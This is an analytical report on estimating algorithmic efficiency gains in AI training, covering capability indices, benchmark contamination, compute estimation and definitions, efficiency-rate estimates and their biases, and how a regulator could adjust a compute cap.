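The earlier method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores. To draw error bars, Ho and colleagues moved one value at a time until the fit became 5% worse. This is useful for checking how sensitive the fit is to each value, but the 5% is arbitrary and the resulting range has no stated probability of containing the true value. The new method calculates how plausible each combination of values is, given the scores. Epoch publishes the average for each model with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions are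 right. An analyst can use the same output to calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. A regulator could use this probability, for instance by ruling that a new model matches the reference model once there is an even chance that it is at least as capable.

The new method gives each benchmark its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks count for less. Epoch also now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The original study accepted any model with at least four scores, even if they were all close to 0% or 100% and so gave little information about the model's capability.

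The intervals don't cover every source of uncertainty. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals also assume that the scores are genuine and that one number is enough to describe a model's capability.

The new method can't handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 17 November 2026) reported that the results also depend on this adjustment. The formula suggests why. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone would place a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would place it 22 points above. The model's other scores also affect the estimate, so using 99% instead of 99.9% would change its published ECI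 by less than 11 points. But three points are equivalent to a doubling of compute, and the models with perfect scores are the most capable ones.

### What happens when an index changes version

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model, scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, a far stronger model, scored 65 in November 2026. Taken at face value, these scores imply that the best models made no progress in over a year. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's model took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If Fable took more, the scores would also imply that efficiency had got worse.

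The scores come from different versions of the index. Version 4.0 replaced several tests that the leading models had mastered, and VentureBeat reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50. In June 2026, version 4.1 upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to multi-step tasks that use tools. Version 4.1.1 followed in August with better AI models for grading the answers, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that scores rose slightly as a result, even though the models being tested were the same. Version 4.2 came out in September. Version 5, released on 27 October, added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. By late autumn the index was on version 5.0.1.

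| Version | Date | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.0 | Until January 2026 | 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 50 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | 63 |
| 5 | October 2026 | 58 |

These changes are sensible for the index's main users, who want to know which model to buy this month, but they make the index unsuitable for a law that refers to a fixed score. A rule based on the compute needed to score 65 would have changed meaning several times within a year, and so would any forecast in the same terms.

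The ECI avoids the worst of this because it estimates the difficulty of new tests from models that have also taken old ones. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, where GPT-5 is at 150 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

A regulator that prefers a weighted average could link the versions itself by running perhaps twenty models through both and using the pairs of scores to convert one scale to the other. Statistical agencies do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index, calculating the index with both the old and new baskets for one period. Defining the protected capability by naming reference models instead of a score would also help. "As capable as GPT-5" keeps its meaning when the tests change, as long as someone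 can still run GPT-5. Companies withdraw old models from service, so the law would have to require them to keep the reference models available for testing.

### Contamination and training aimed at the tests

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, often by accident, because people post them online. Developers can also deliberately train on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark. In both cases, the model's score rises more than its capability.

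Later models' scores are usually inflated more than earlier ones', because a test leaks more the longer it has been public and developers have more time to prepare for it. Later models then seem to reach an old level of capability with less compute than they really need, and an indexed cap falls too fast. Inflating every model's score equally would do little harm to an estimate of efficiency. Under a cap, some developers might instead want to score badly, because slower measured progress would keep the cap higher.

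Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. Results from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index are consistent with this. For the first time, most of the index (60%) rests on private questions or answers, and Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best proprietary and open-weight models had widened from 3 points to 12. Training aimed at public tests could explain the wider gap, but so could a real weakness in the skills that version 5 added. Either would make efficiency estimates less reliable, because outsiders know the training compute mainly of open-weight models. If those models are weaker than their public scores suggest, estimates based on those scores overstate progress.

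Private tests are the obvious remedy, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs them. For example, Anthropic publishes its own ECI for new models, which adds the company's internal benchmarks to Epoch's method. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the results were available only as a chart, so the author had to read the values off it. A regulator could let independent auditors see the questions, and could also commission new questions similar to those in an old public test. If a model does much worse on the new questions, the difference roughly measures how much its old score was inflated.

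New tests are also biased. Hardly anyone in 2023 trained models to use software tools over many steps, so models from that year do very badly on tests of this skill, and an index full of such tests makes progress since then look enormous. Such an index fairly measures how much less compute it now takes to build a model that is useful for today's work, but a cap that protects a capability defined in 2023 needs tests of what the 2023 model could do.

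### Estimating undisclosed training compute

Few companies publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it by the same two methods that engineers use, but with less information. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for each. Starting from the model's design:

training compute = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples × passes through the data

In a forward pass, the model processes an example and makes a prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, takes about twice as many operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of three. In a language model, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a fragment of text). The formula then becomes 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

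Counting all of a model's parameters is an easy mistake when only some are active for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute about tenfold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 0.3 when they could not work it out. For 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running for 90 days, this assumption gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the true utilisation was 0.4, the correct figure is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third more.

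Both methods work reasonably well for open-weight models, whose developers usually disclose the model's size and often the amount of data. For many proprietary models, outsiders know neither, so they must guess or leave the model out. Leaving models out can distort a trend. For example, OpenAI's o1 probably reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and with less compute, but there is no good estimate of o1's compute. Without o1, Grok 3 appears to be the first model at that level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then matches it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, which makes the whole field appear to have become ten times as efficient in a week.

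Epoch AI maintains the main public database of such estimates and labels its confidence in each one. Since 2024, it has defined these labels by 90% confidence intervals, according to its *Changelog*. This is good practice, but it doesn't protect against simple errors. In late 2025 an analyst combined the database with Artificial Analysis scores, and an early version of the work suggested that the compute needed for a given score was falling by about 200× a year. A couple of entries with faulty compute figures had inflated the result, including those for Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. After corrections, the same approach gave about 60×. A cap adjusted by the faulty figure for a year would have been more than three times too tight.

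These few errors had a large effect because the analyst was looking for the least compute at each level of capability. An entry that is far too low becomes the new record, while one that is far too high makes little difference unless it is the first at its level. Ordinary noise also lowers the minimum. Suppose ten equally capable models each took 10²⁴ FLOP, and the estimates are wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction. The lowest estimate will typically be about 4 × 10²³, which looks like a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency even though there was none. This bias grows as developers release more models, so somebody should check every record-setting entry by hand before it affects a cap.

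### Deciding which compute to count

Even an accurate compute figure is ambiguous until the regulator says which computation it includes. Legal definitions and research databases differ on this, as Epoch AI described in 2025.

| Use of compute | EU AI Act | Former US executive order | Epoch's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Post-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
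| Generating synthetic data | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Generally not counted | Generally not counted | Not counted |
| Training reward models | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Most importantly, the efficiency estimate and the cap should use the same definition of training compute. If a cap counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, as an EU-style definition would, a regulator can't simply divide it by an efficiency gain calculated from Epoch's figures. If the figures omit a constant share of compute, the omission cancels out when the analyst divides old compute by new, but if that share grows over time, it looks like an improvement in efficiency.

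Post-training is the most likely source of that error. Epoch's stated rule is to include it, but many of the published figures seem to cover only pre-training. This made little difference when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90% to 99% of the total. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. In 2025, Epoch found that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and thought it could soon make up most of the total. If post-training compute grows from almost nothing to the same size as pre-training, an estimate of efficiency gains that leaves it out will be too high by a factor of two.

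Distillation can produce a much larger discrepancy. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher model and 10²⁴ FLOP on a smaller student that learns from the teacher's outputs. The student's compute is 10²⁴ FLOP if the teacher's training is excluded and slightly more than 10²⁶ if it is included, about a hundredfold difference. Ho and colleagues avoided the question by dropping distilled models from their estimate, but developers often don't say whether they used distillation.

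Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the purpose of the cap, as does the choice between catch-up and frontier progress. The regulator should count only the student's compute if the cap is meant to stop others from reproducing an existing capability when the teacher is available to them. If the cap is meant to hold back capabilities that no model has yet, the regulator should add the teacher's compute, because the student could not exist without the teacher. The regulator also needs a rule for teachers with several students. Adding the teacher's full compute to each student's total counts the same operations repeatedly, but dividing it among the students lets a developer lower each total by training more of them.

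Synthetic data is training material written by another model. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. It is hard to decide which compute to count, because developers also use models to filter and rewrite data and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, raise the same problem. All of these usually take less compute than training a teacher model, so a simple rule that everyone applies in the same way may be better than one that counts everything.

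### Inference compute that replaces training

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in 2025, and 50 with extended reasoning, which takes more inference compute. Newer models tend to reason for longer, so part of the apparent fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score comes from using more compute at inference.

People disagree about whether to correct for differences in inference compute. Some argue that the regulator should test every model at its highest inference setting and count the whole improvement as efficiency. A cap on training compute doesn't limit inference, so a developer could get round it by running a smaller model for longer to reach the forbidden capability. The cost of a single dangerous task may also be small for someone determined to carry it out. Others reply that inference on the hardest tasks is expensive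 enough to limit what people can do, and that comparing a quick answer from an old model with hours of work from a new one confuses training compute with inference compute.

A fixed budget would deal with much of this. The regulator could allow each model the same amount of money per task, set at what a serious misuser might pay, and let it be used in whatever way gives the best result. The regulator would have to do the same for tools, because coding environments and web search also raise performance without further training, as Epoch AI notes.

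### The rules a regulator would have to write down

Two competent teams could make different choices at almost every step above and get very different rates. To get the same answer from both, the regulator would have to specify at least the following:

- The reference models that define the protected capability, and who keeps them available for testing.
- The levels of capability at which to measure, how many models must have reached a level before it counts, and whether to round scores.
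- The tests, their weights and their versions, how many of them are private, and how to link old results to new ones when a test changes.
- The prompts, tools, graders and spending limit for each task.
- For a statistical index, the cut-off date for data, the anchor models, the treatment of perfect scores, and the probability at which a new model counts as matching the reference.
- Which uses of compute to include, in the same words as the cap itself, with separate rules for teacher models and synthetic data.
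- What evidence of compute to accept, what to do about models with no reliable figure, and who checks an entry that sets a new record.
- Whether a corrected error changes the current cap or only the next one.

Before the law takes effect, the regulator could give these rules and the same raw data to two separate teams. If their estimates of the gain differ by more than about 1.5×, the rules still leave too much to each team's judgment, because a difference that large would account for most of the error the cap can tolerate.

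## Estimating the rate of improvement from released models

Researchers estimate the rate of efficiency growth from a list of released models that includes each model's release date, training compute and capability score. They can either track the least compute used to reach a chosen capability level over time, or fit an equation that relates capability to compute and release date. Both methods give estimates of several-fold growth per year, but the exact figure depends heavily on choices that should make little difference.

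### Following the cheapest model at each level

The analyst who combined Epoch AI's compute figures with Artificial Analysis scores in late 2025 used models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 30 points on the index.
2. List every model that scores at least that much, in order of release.
3. Keep a model only if it took less compute than every earlier model on the list.
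4. Plot the logarithm (base 10) of each remaining model's compute against its release date, and fit a straight line.
5. If the line falls by s a year, the efficiency growth rate is 10^s.

At the 30-point threshold, 31 models qualified, and five of them set a record for low compute. The line fell by 1.22 a year on a log10 scale, which gives an improvement rate of 10^1.22, or about 17× a year. The analyst repeated this calculation at every multiple of five points.

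| Threshold on the index | Models that set a record | Efficiency growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× a year |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16× a year. The analyst also averaged the slopes, excluding thresholds of 50 and above and giving more weight to those with more data. This gave 57×, usually rounded to 60×. That average depends heavily on the 30,000× at 45 points, and leaving out that threshold lowers it to about 25×.

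The absurd 30,000× figure comes from extrapolating a short period to a full year. The record-setting models at 45 points all appeared within seven months of 2025, during which the fitted line falls roughly 300-fold. Part of the fall comes from starting the line at Grok 3, but the analyst removed that model and still got more than 3,000× a year. At 10 points, only three models set records, and refitting the line without one of them gives anything from 1.2× to ten million times a year, depending on which model is removed.

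For the lowest thresholds, the line starts too high and then falls too steeply. It starts with GPT-4, the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, and training GPT-4 took far more compute than was needed to score 5. Weaker models from before 2023 are left out because they lack either a score or a compute figure. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 but has no compute estimate.

The result also depends on which compute figures the analyst trusts. The table uses those that Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely". With only the "confident" figures, the median is 13× and the weighted average is 47×. With every available figure, the median rises to 70×, while the weighted average hardly changes. The median is the better summary because a single extreme threshold can't move it much, but even the median varies by a factor of five depending on which figures are included.

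One critic argued that the results came mainly from two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers are widely thought to have used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The analyst reran the calculation without them and got 44× for the weighted average and the same 16× for the median, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's broader suggestion is still useful to a regulator. An inefficient developer is easier to overtake than an efficient one, so a single rate may not describe either accurately. If the model that defines the protected capability was trained inefficiently, the compute needed to match it will probably fall very quickly at first and more slowly afterwards.

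Comparing two models from the same developer avoids some of these difficulties. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B and then, seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on most tests. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40× a year. Some of the reduction came from shifting compute from training to use, because the newer model reasons at length before answering. It costs about as much per token as the older one but uses many more tokens, so it is more expensive to run.

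Ho and colleagues, whose 2025 paper introduced the method behind the ECI, tried a similar approach as a check on their main result. They grouped models into bands of capability, such as 1.2 to 1.5 on their original scale, and required at least three record-setting models in each. Their ten bands gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. The band from 1.2 to 1.5 gave 400×, but the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10×. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

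They also describe how an estimate based on only two models can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 took about a fifth of the compute for similar performance. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. The methods of the whole field did not become five times as efficient in that month. OpenAI was probably already ahead of xAI and happened to release its model second.

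### The forecast for September 2026

The late-2025 analyst combined the 16× and 60× figures with earlier research and settled on 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2× and 200×. To make this testable, the analyst forecast the least compute needed to train a model that matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score of 65 by 29 September 2026, a year after its release. The forecast was about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of what DeepSeek's model took, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴.

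The critic forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a rate of about 13×, with a narrower interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Although the two disagreed sharply about the method, their central forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6. However, the critic expected any figure based on this index to overstate real progress, because developers increasingly train for the tests.

The date has passed, but the forecasts can't be scored as written because Artificial Analysis has changed the index. Checking them would require running the 2025 tests on the small models released since then, with a reliable compute figure for each. Nobody appears to have published such a run.

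### Fitting an equation to the whole history

An equation can use every model on the list, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced what became the standard estimate in this way. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by loss on three collections of text that researchers had used throughout. They started from a known scaling law:

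L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. To model algorithmic progress, the researchers assumed that parameters and tokens each became more useful at their own constant exponential rate. Fitting the equation to the data gives the two rates.

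Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so reductions in parameters and data multiply. If better methods halved both the parameters and the data needed every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every eight months. The overall estimate was also eight months, although the two reductions were not equal. This is a 2.8× improvement per year, and is the source of the 3× figure that many later papers quote.

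The uncertainty around the eight-month estimate widened greatly between versions of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues). The preprint gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year. The version published at the NeurIPS conference kept the central estimate but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The change is larger than it looks, because a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same evidence. Epoch AI explains that the researchers recalculated the interval with updated data.

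The choice of equation seems to account for much of the new width. The researchers had tried about 90 variants, and several predicted the data about equally well. In the published version, their preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. That interval leaves out uncertainty about which equation is right. Pooling the variants gives 7.5 months, with a range of 1.7 to 22.5 months.

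The estimate also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the post-training methods behind reasoning models. It counts cleaner data as algorithmic progress because the equation can't separate the two. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but the researchers did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data.

### Working through the 2025 calculation

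The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues replaced loss with the capability score that became the ECI. This let them include recent models and some of the effects of post-training. Their equation is simpler:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability on their original scale and F is its training compute in FLOP. The constant k determines how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally capable. Then

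k ln F(old) + b(old) = k ln F(new) + b(new)

and rearranging gives

F(old) / F(new) = exp((b(new) − b(old)) / k)

The efficiency growth rate is therefore exp(Δb / k), where Δb is the rise in b over a year.

The researchers first had to find k. They looked for families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so that any difference in capability within a family came from compute alone. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With that value they calculated b for every other model in the data, and found that among the most capable models of their time it rose by 0.297 a year. The result is

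exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6× a year

The weak point is k, which is based on twelve models from one company. The result changes greatly if k is taken from one model family instead of the average across families.

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency growth rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× a year | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
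| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A lower k raises the answer in two ways. If compute contributes less to capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement, so Δb is larger. The formula then divides Δb by the smaller k and takes the exponential. The answer is sensitive even to rounding, since the formula gives 28× with the rounded figures for LLaMA 3.1, while the paper reports 20×, presumably from unrounded ones. Ho and colleagues don't know why this family gives such a low k. They suspect that the result is wrong but had no good reason to leave it out.

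Each interval in the table is calculated with k fixed at that row's value, so it reflects only the uncertainty in the trend of b. No single row shows the full uncertainty, which the researchers put at 1× to 50×.

k could also be estimated from every model with a compute figure, which provides far more data. That raises k to 0.22 and lowers the rate to 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 6.5×. But this k is probably too high. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A single regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together gives a rate of 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×, which implies a k of about 0.12. Because compute has grown over time, small changes in the data can change how much of the improvement this regression attributes to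 compute and how much to release date.

The estimated rate also depends on which models the researchers use for the trend in b. The 6× comes from the models that were most capable when they came out. If the researchers instead follow the models with the highest b, those that do best for their compute, the rate is 9×, with estimates from 3× to 40×. The higher figure may be more relevant for a cap, because small, very efficient models can have a high b without being the most capable, and their developers' methods show what someone could achieve under the limit.

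Excluding distilled models changed the estimate less than one might expect. When the researchers put them back, they could add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the rate was about 5×. However, some of the supposedly undistilled models may also have used distillation.

### Why developers' choices can bias the estimate

More data would narrow these intervals but would not remove a bias that Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified in the 2024 estimate. That estimate's equation assumes that all developers' methods are equally good in any given year. But some developers have better methods than others, and developers learn a good deal about the quality of their own methods from small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use.

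Suppose two developers release equally capable models in the same year. One has excellent methods and uses 10²⁴ FLOP, while the other has poor methods and uses 10²⁵. An analyst who can't see the difference in methods will conclude that the extra compute had no effect. The analyst will then attribute nearly all the progress from year to year to better algorithms, and so overestimate how fast algorithms improve.

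The estimated rate can also be too low. If the developers with the best methods have the most compute and data, the analyst will attribute some of the gains from their methods to scale.

Whitfill proves this for a simplified version of the 2024 equation that includes only the amount of data. Let ε be the amount by which a developer's methods are better or worse than the trend for that year. The equation becomes

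ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − βε

where Y is the year of the model and Y₀ is the reference year. The rate of progress is β_year / β. An analyst who leaves out ε gets a biased rate, and the bias has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε. If developers with better methods use more data, the estimate is too low, and if they use less, it is too high. The proof assumes that datasets have grown over time, that more data helps, that methods have improved and that any negative relationship between data and quality is not too strong.

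To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Nobody knows the true correlation, or even whether it is positive. Whitfill also warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers' methods differ.

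Some evidence suggests that the actual bias makes progress look faster than it is. Experiments that varied the amount of data and kept the algorithms fixed found a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04 from released models. The rate of progress is β_year / β, so if 0.37 is right, the study's estimate of that rate could be too high by a factor of about nine.

That factor applies to the exponent, so it makes the halving time nine times as long rather than dividing 2.8× a year by nine. If the correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Efficiency would then improve by only 1.1× a year, and a cap would hardly need adjusting.

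Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure and says the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Direct comparisons also make a rate as low as 1.1× hard to believe. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year. However, gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a stronger model, in which case part of the gain came from distillation.

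The 2025 method is less exposed to this bias because it finds k within families, where the methods are the same for every model. The drawback is that it relies on only twelve models. The choice of which models to follow afterwards can still introduce a bias.

Whitfill suggests that researchers either run an experiment that assigns compute or algorithms at random, or find something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their methods. Export controls on chips probably don't qualify, because a developer that is short of chips has more reason to improve its algorithms.

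If a binding cap led every leading developer to train just below the limit, the quality of their methods would no longer affect how much compute they used. But the regulator would no longer be able to observe how capability varies with compute at the top of the range. It would need other evidence, probably from experiments, to estimate k.

### What falling prices can add

Companies publish what they charge to use their models, so an analyst can track the price of a given level of performance as a possible substitute for training compute when the compute is unknown. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

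Improvement can be much faster in individual cases. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in early 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, a price drop of more than 80× a year.

These figures measure the cost of running a model, which can fall without any reduction in the compute needed to train one. Chips get cheaper, and providers cut their profit margins when competition increases. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out that savings from lower margins end once prices reach the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for much longer.

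Developers can lower a model's running cost by using more training compute. Halving the number of parameters roughly halves the computation needed to generate each token. The developer can keep the smaller model equally capable by training it on more data. If that takes more than twice as many tokens, training compute rises while the price falls. Reasoning models, by contrast, reach the same capability with less training but more computation for each answer. An adjustment rule based on prices could therefore tighten a cap when training had become no more efficient, or fail to account for a real gain.

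*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the technical part. It calculates the full cost of running a benchmark, including the extra tokens that newer models use, and finds that the price of a given level of performance fell by 5× to 10× a year for frontier models. It then looks only at open models, which many companies can compete to host, and divides out the falling price of hardware, which leaves a decline of about 3× a year.

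Price estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work by Epoch AI, which found that the price of an output token fell by 10× to 1,000× a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5× a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2× on another. The choice of fitting method can matter just as much. On Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark, an ordinary regression of cost on date gave a halving time of 2.4 months (about 31× a year), while regressing date on cost gave 1.0 month (about 3,200× a year).

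The 3× figure is a useful check because it comes from different data. It suggests that the methods for running models are also improving severalfold each year, and it gives a little support to the lower estimates for training. It can't replace those estimates, because the cap limits training compute.

### Weighing the estimates together

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, reviewed the estimates in an essay for Epoch AI. His best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2× and 50×. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said that his answer might change daily. He was more confident that the rate is at least severalfold a year, because different methods are all consistent with this and direct comparisons, such as the one between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, support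 it.

Ho's review includes a further estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), of 3× a year with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. It also shows that little is known about post-training, because developers publish few figures for the compute it uses. Anthropic has informally estimated 3× a year for post-training, without explaining the estimate. Another study found that early reasoning models brought a gain of about 10× on some benchmarks, but that was a single change, so it is weak evidence about the yearly rate. If post-training did add 3× a year to the 3× from pre-training, the total would be 9×, which is close to Ho's guess, but both numbers are too uncertain to confirm it.

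| Estimate | What it covers | Central rate | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× a year | 1.5× to 64× (published version) |
| Cheapest model at each index level, late 2025 | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted average) | 2× to 30,000× across levels |
| Overall judgement of the same analyst | Catch-up progress | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
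| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pre-training, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Same, most efficient models | Mostly pre-training | 9× | 3× to 40× across families |
| Same, k from all models | Mostly pre-training, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| Same, single regression | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same, cheapest model in each band | Mostly pre-training | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across bands |
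| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Anthropic, informal | Post-training only | 3× | None |
| Epoch AI essay, February 2026 | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models, without hardware gains | 3× | None |
| Roodman | Total cost of running models | 13× | None |

The table contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. Five rows come from one dataset, and the late-2025 analysis used the same collection of compute estimates, so an error in those estimates would affect all of them. The overall judgements are also based partly on the other rows. A regulator who averaged the column would count some of the same evidence several times.

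For a rule that follows the compute needed to match an existing model, the most suitable estimates, though noisy, are those that track the models reaching a given capability level with the least training compute. They include later models regardless of how developers reached that level, and their medians are 10× and 16×. Ho's 10× is a sensible starting point, but an official figure should come with a range at least as wide as his.

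All of these training estimates rest on models released by the end of 2025. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's page listing its work on the subject, includes several later publications on capabilities and on AI's role in research, but no newer estimate of the yearly rate for training. A regulator setting a cap in December 2026 would therefore rely on a rate that excludes that year's models.

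## Testing old and new methods at the same compute

An experiment can avoid the selection bias that Whitfill found in estimates from released models. Researchers train models on the same data with an older method and a newer one, then compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. Because the researchers set the amount of compute, it can't depend on the quality of a developer's methods.

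Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They presented the work at the ICML conference in 2026 and, that November, posted a revision that changed several of the main numbers.

### Swapping the parts

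Today's leading language models are mostly Transformers, a design from 2017 that lets a model relate any token in a passage directly to earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time. They trained every version on the same web text and recorded the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

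| Older part | Newer part | Gain from the newer part |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each layer | Normalisation before each layer | 1.87× |
| SGD, a simple rule for updating parameters | AdamW, which adapts the step for each parameter | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word positions | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05× |

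These gains are small, and their combined effect is less than their product. When the researchers reverted four of the parts together (all but the update rule), the separate results implied a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33×. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T. Parts from the same period work better together, so swapping one alone makes it look more important than it was. A regulator who combined separately measured gains would therefore overstate progress, and should test complete training recipes instead.

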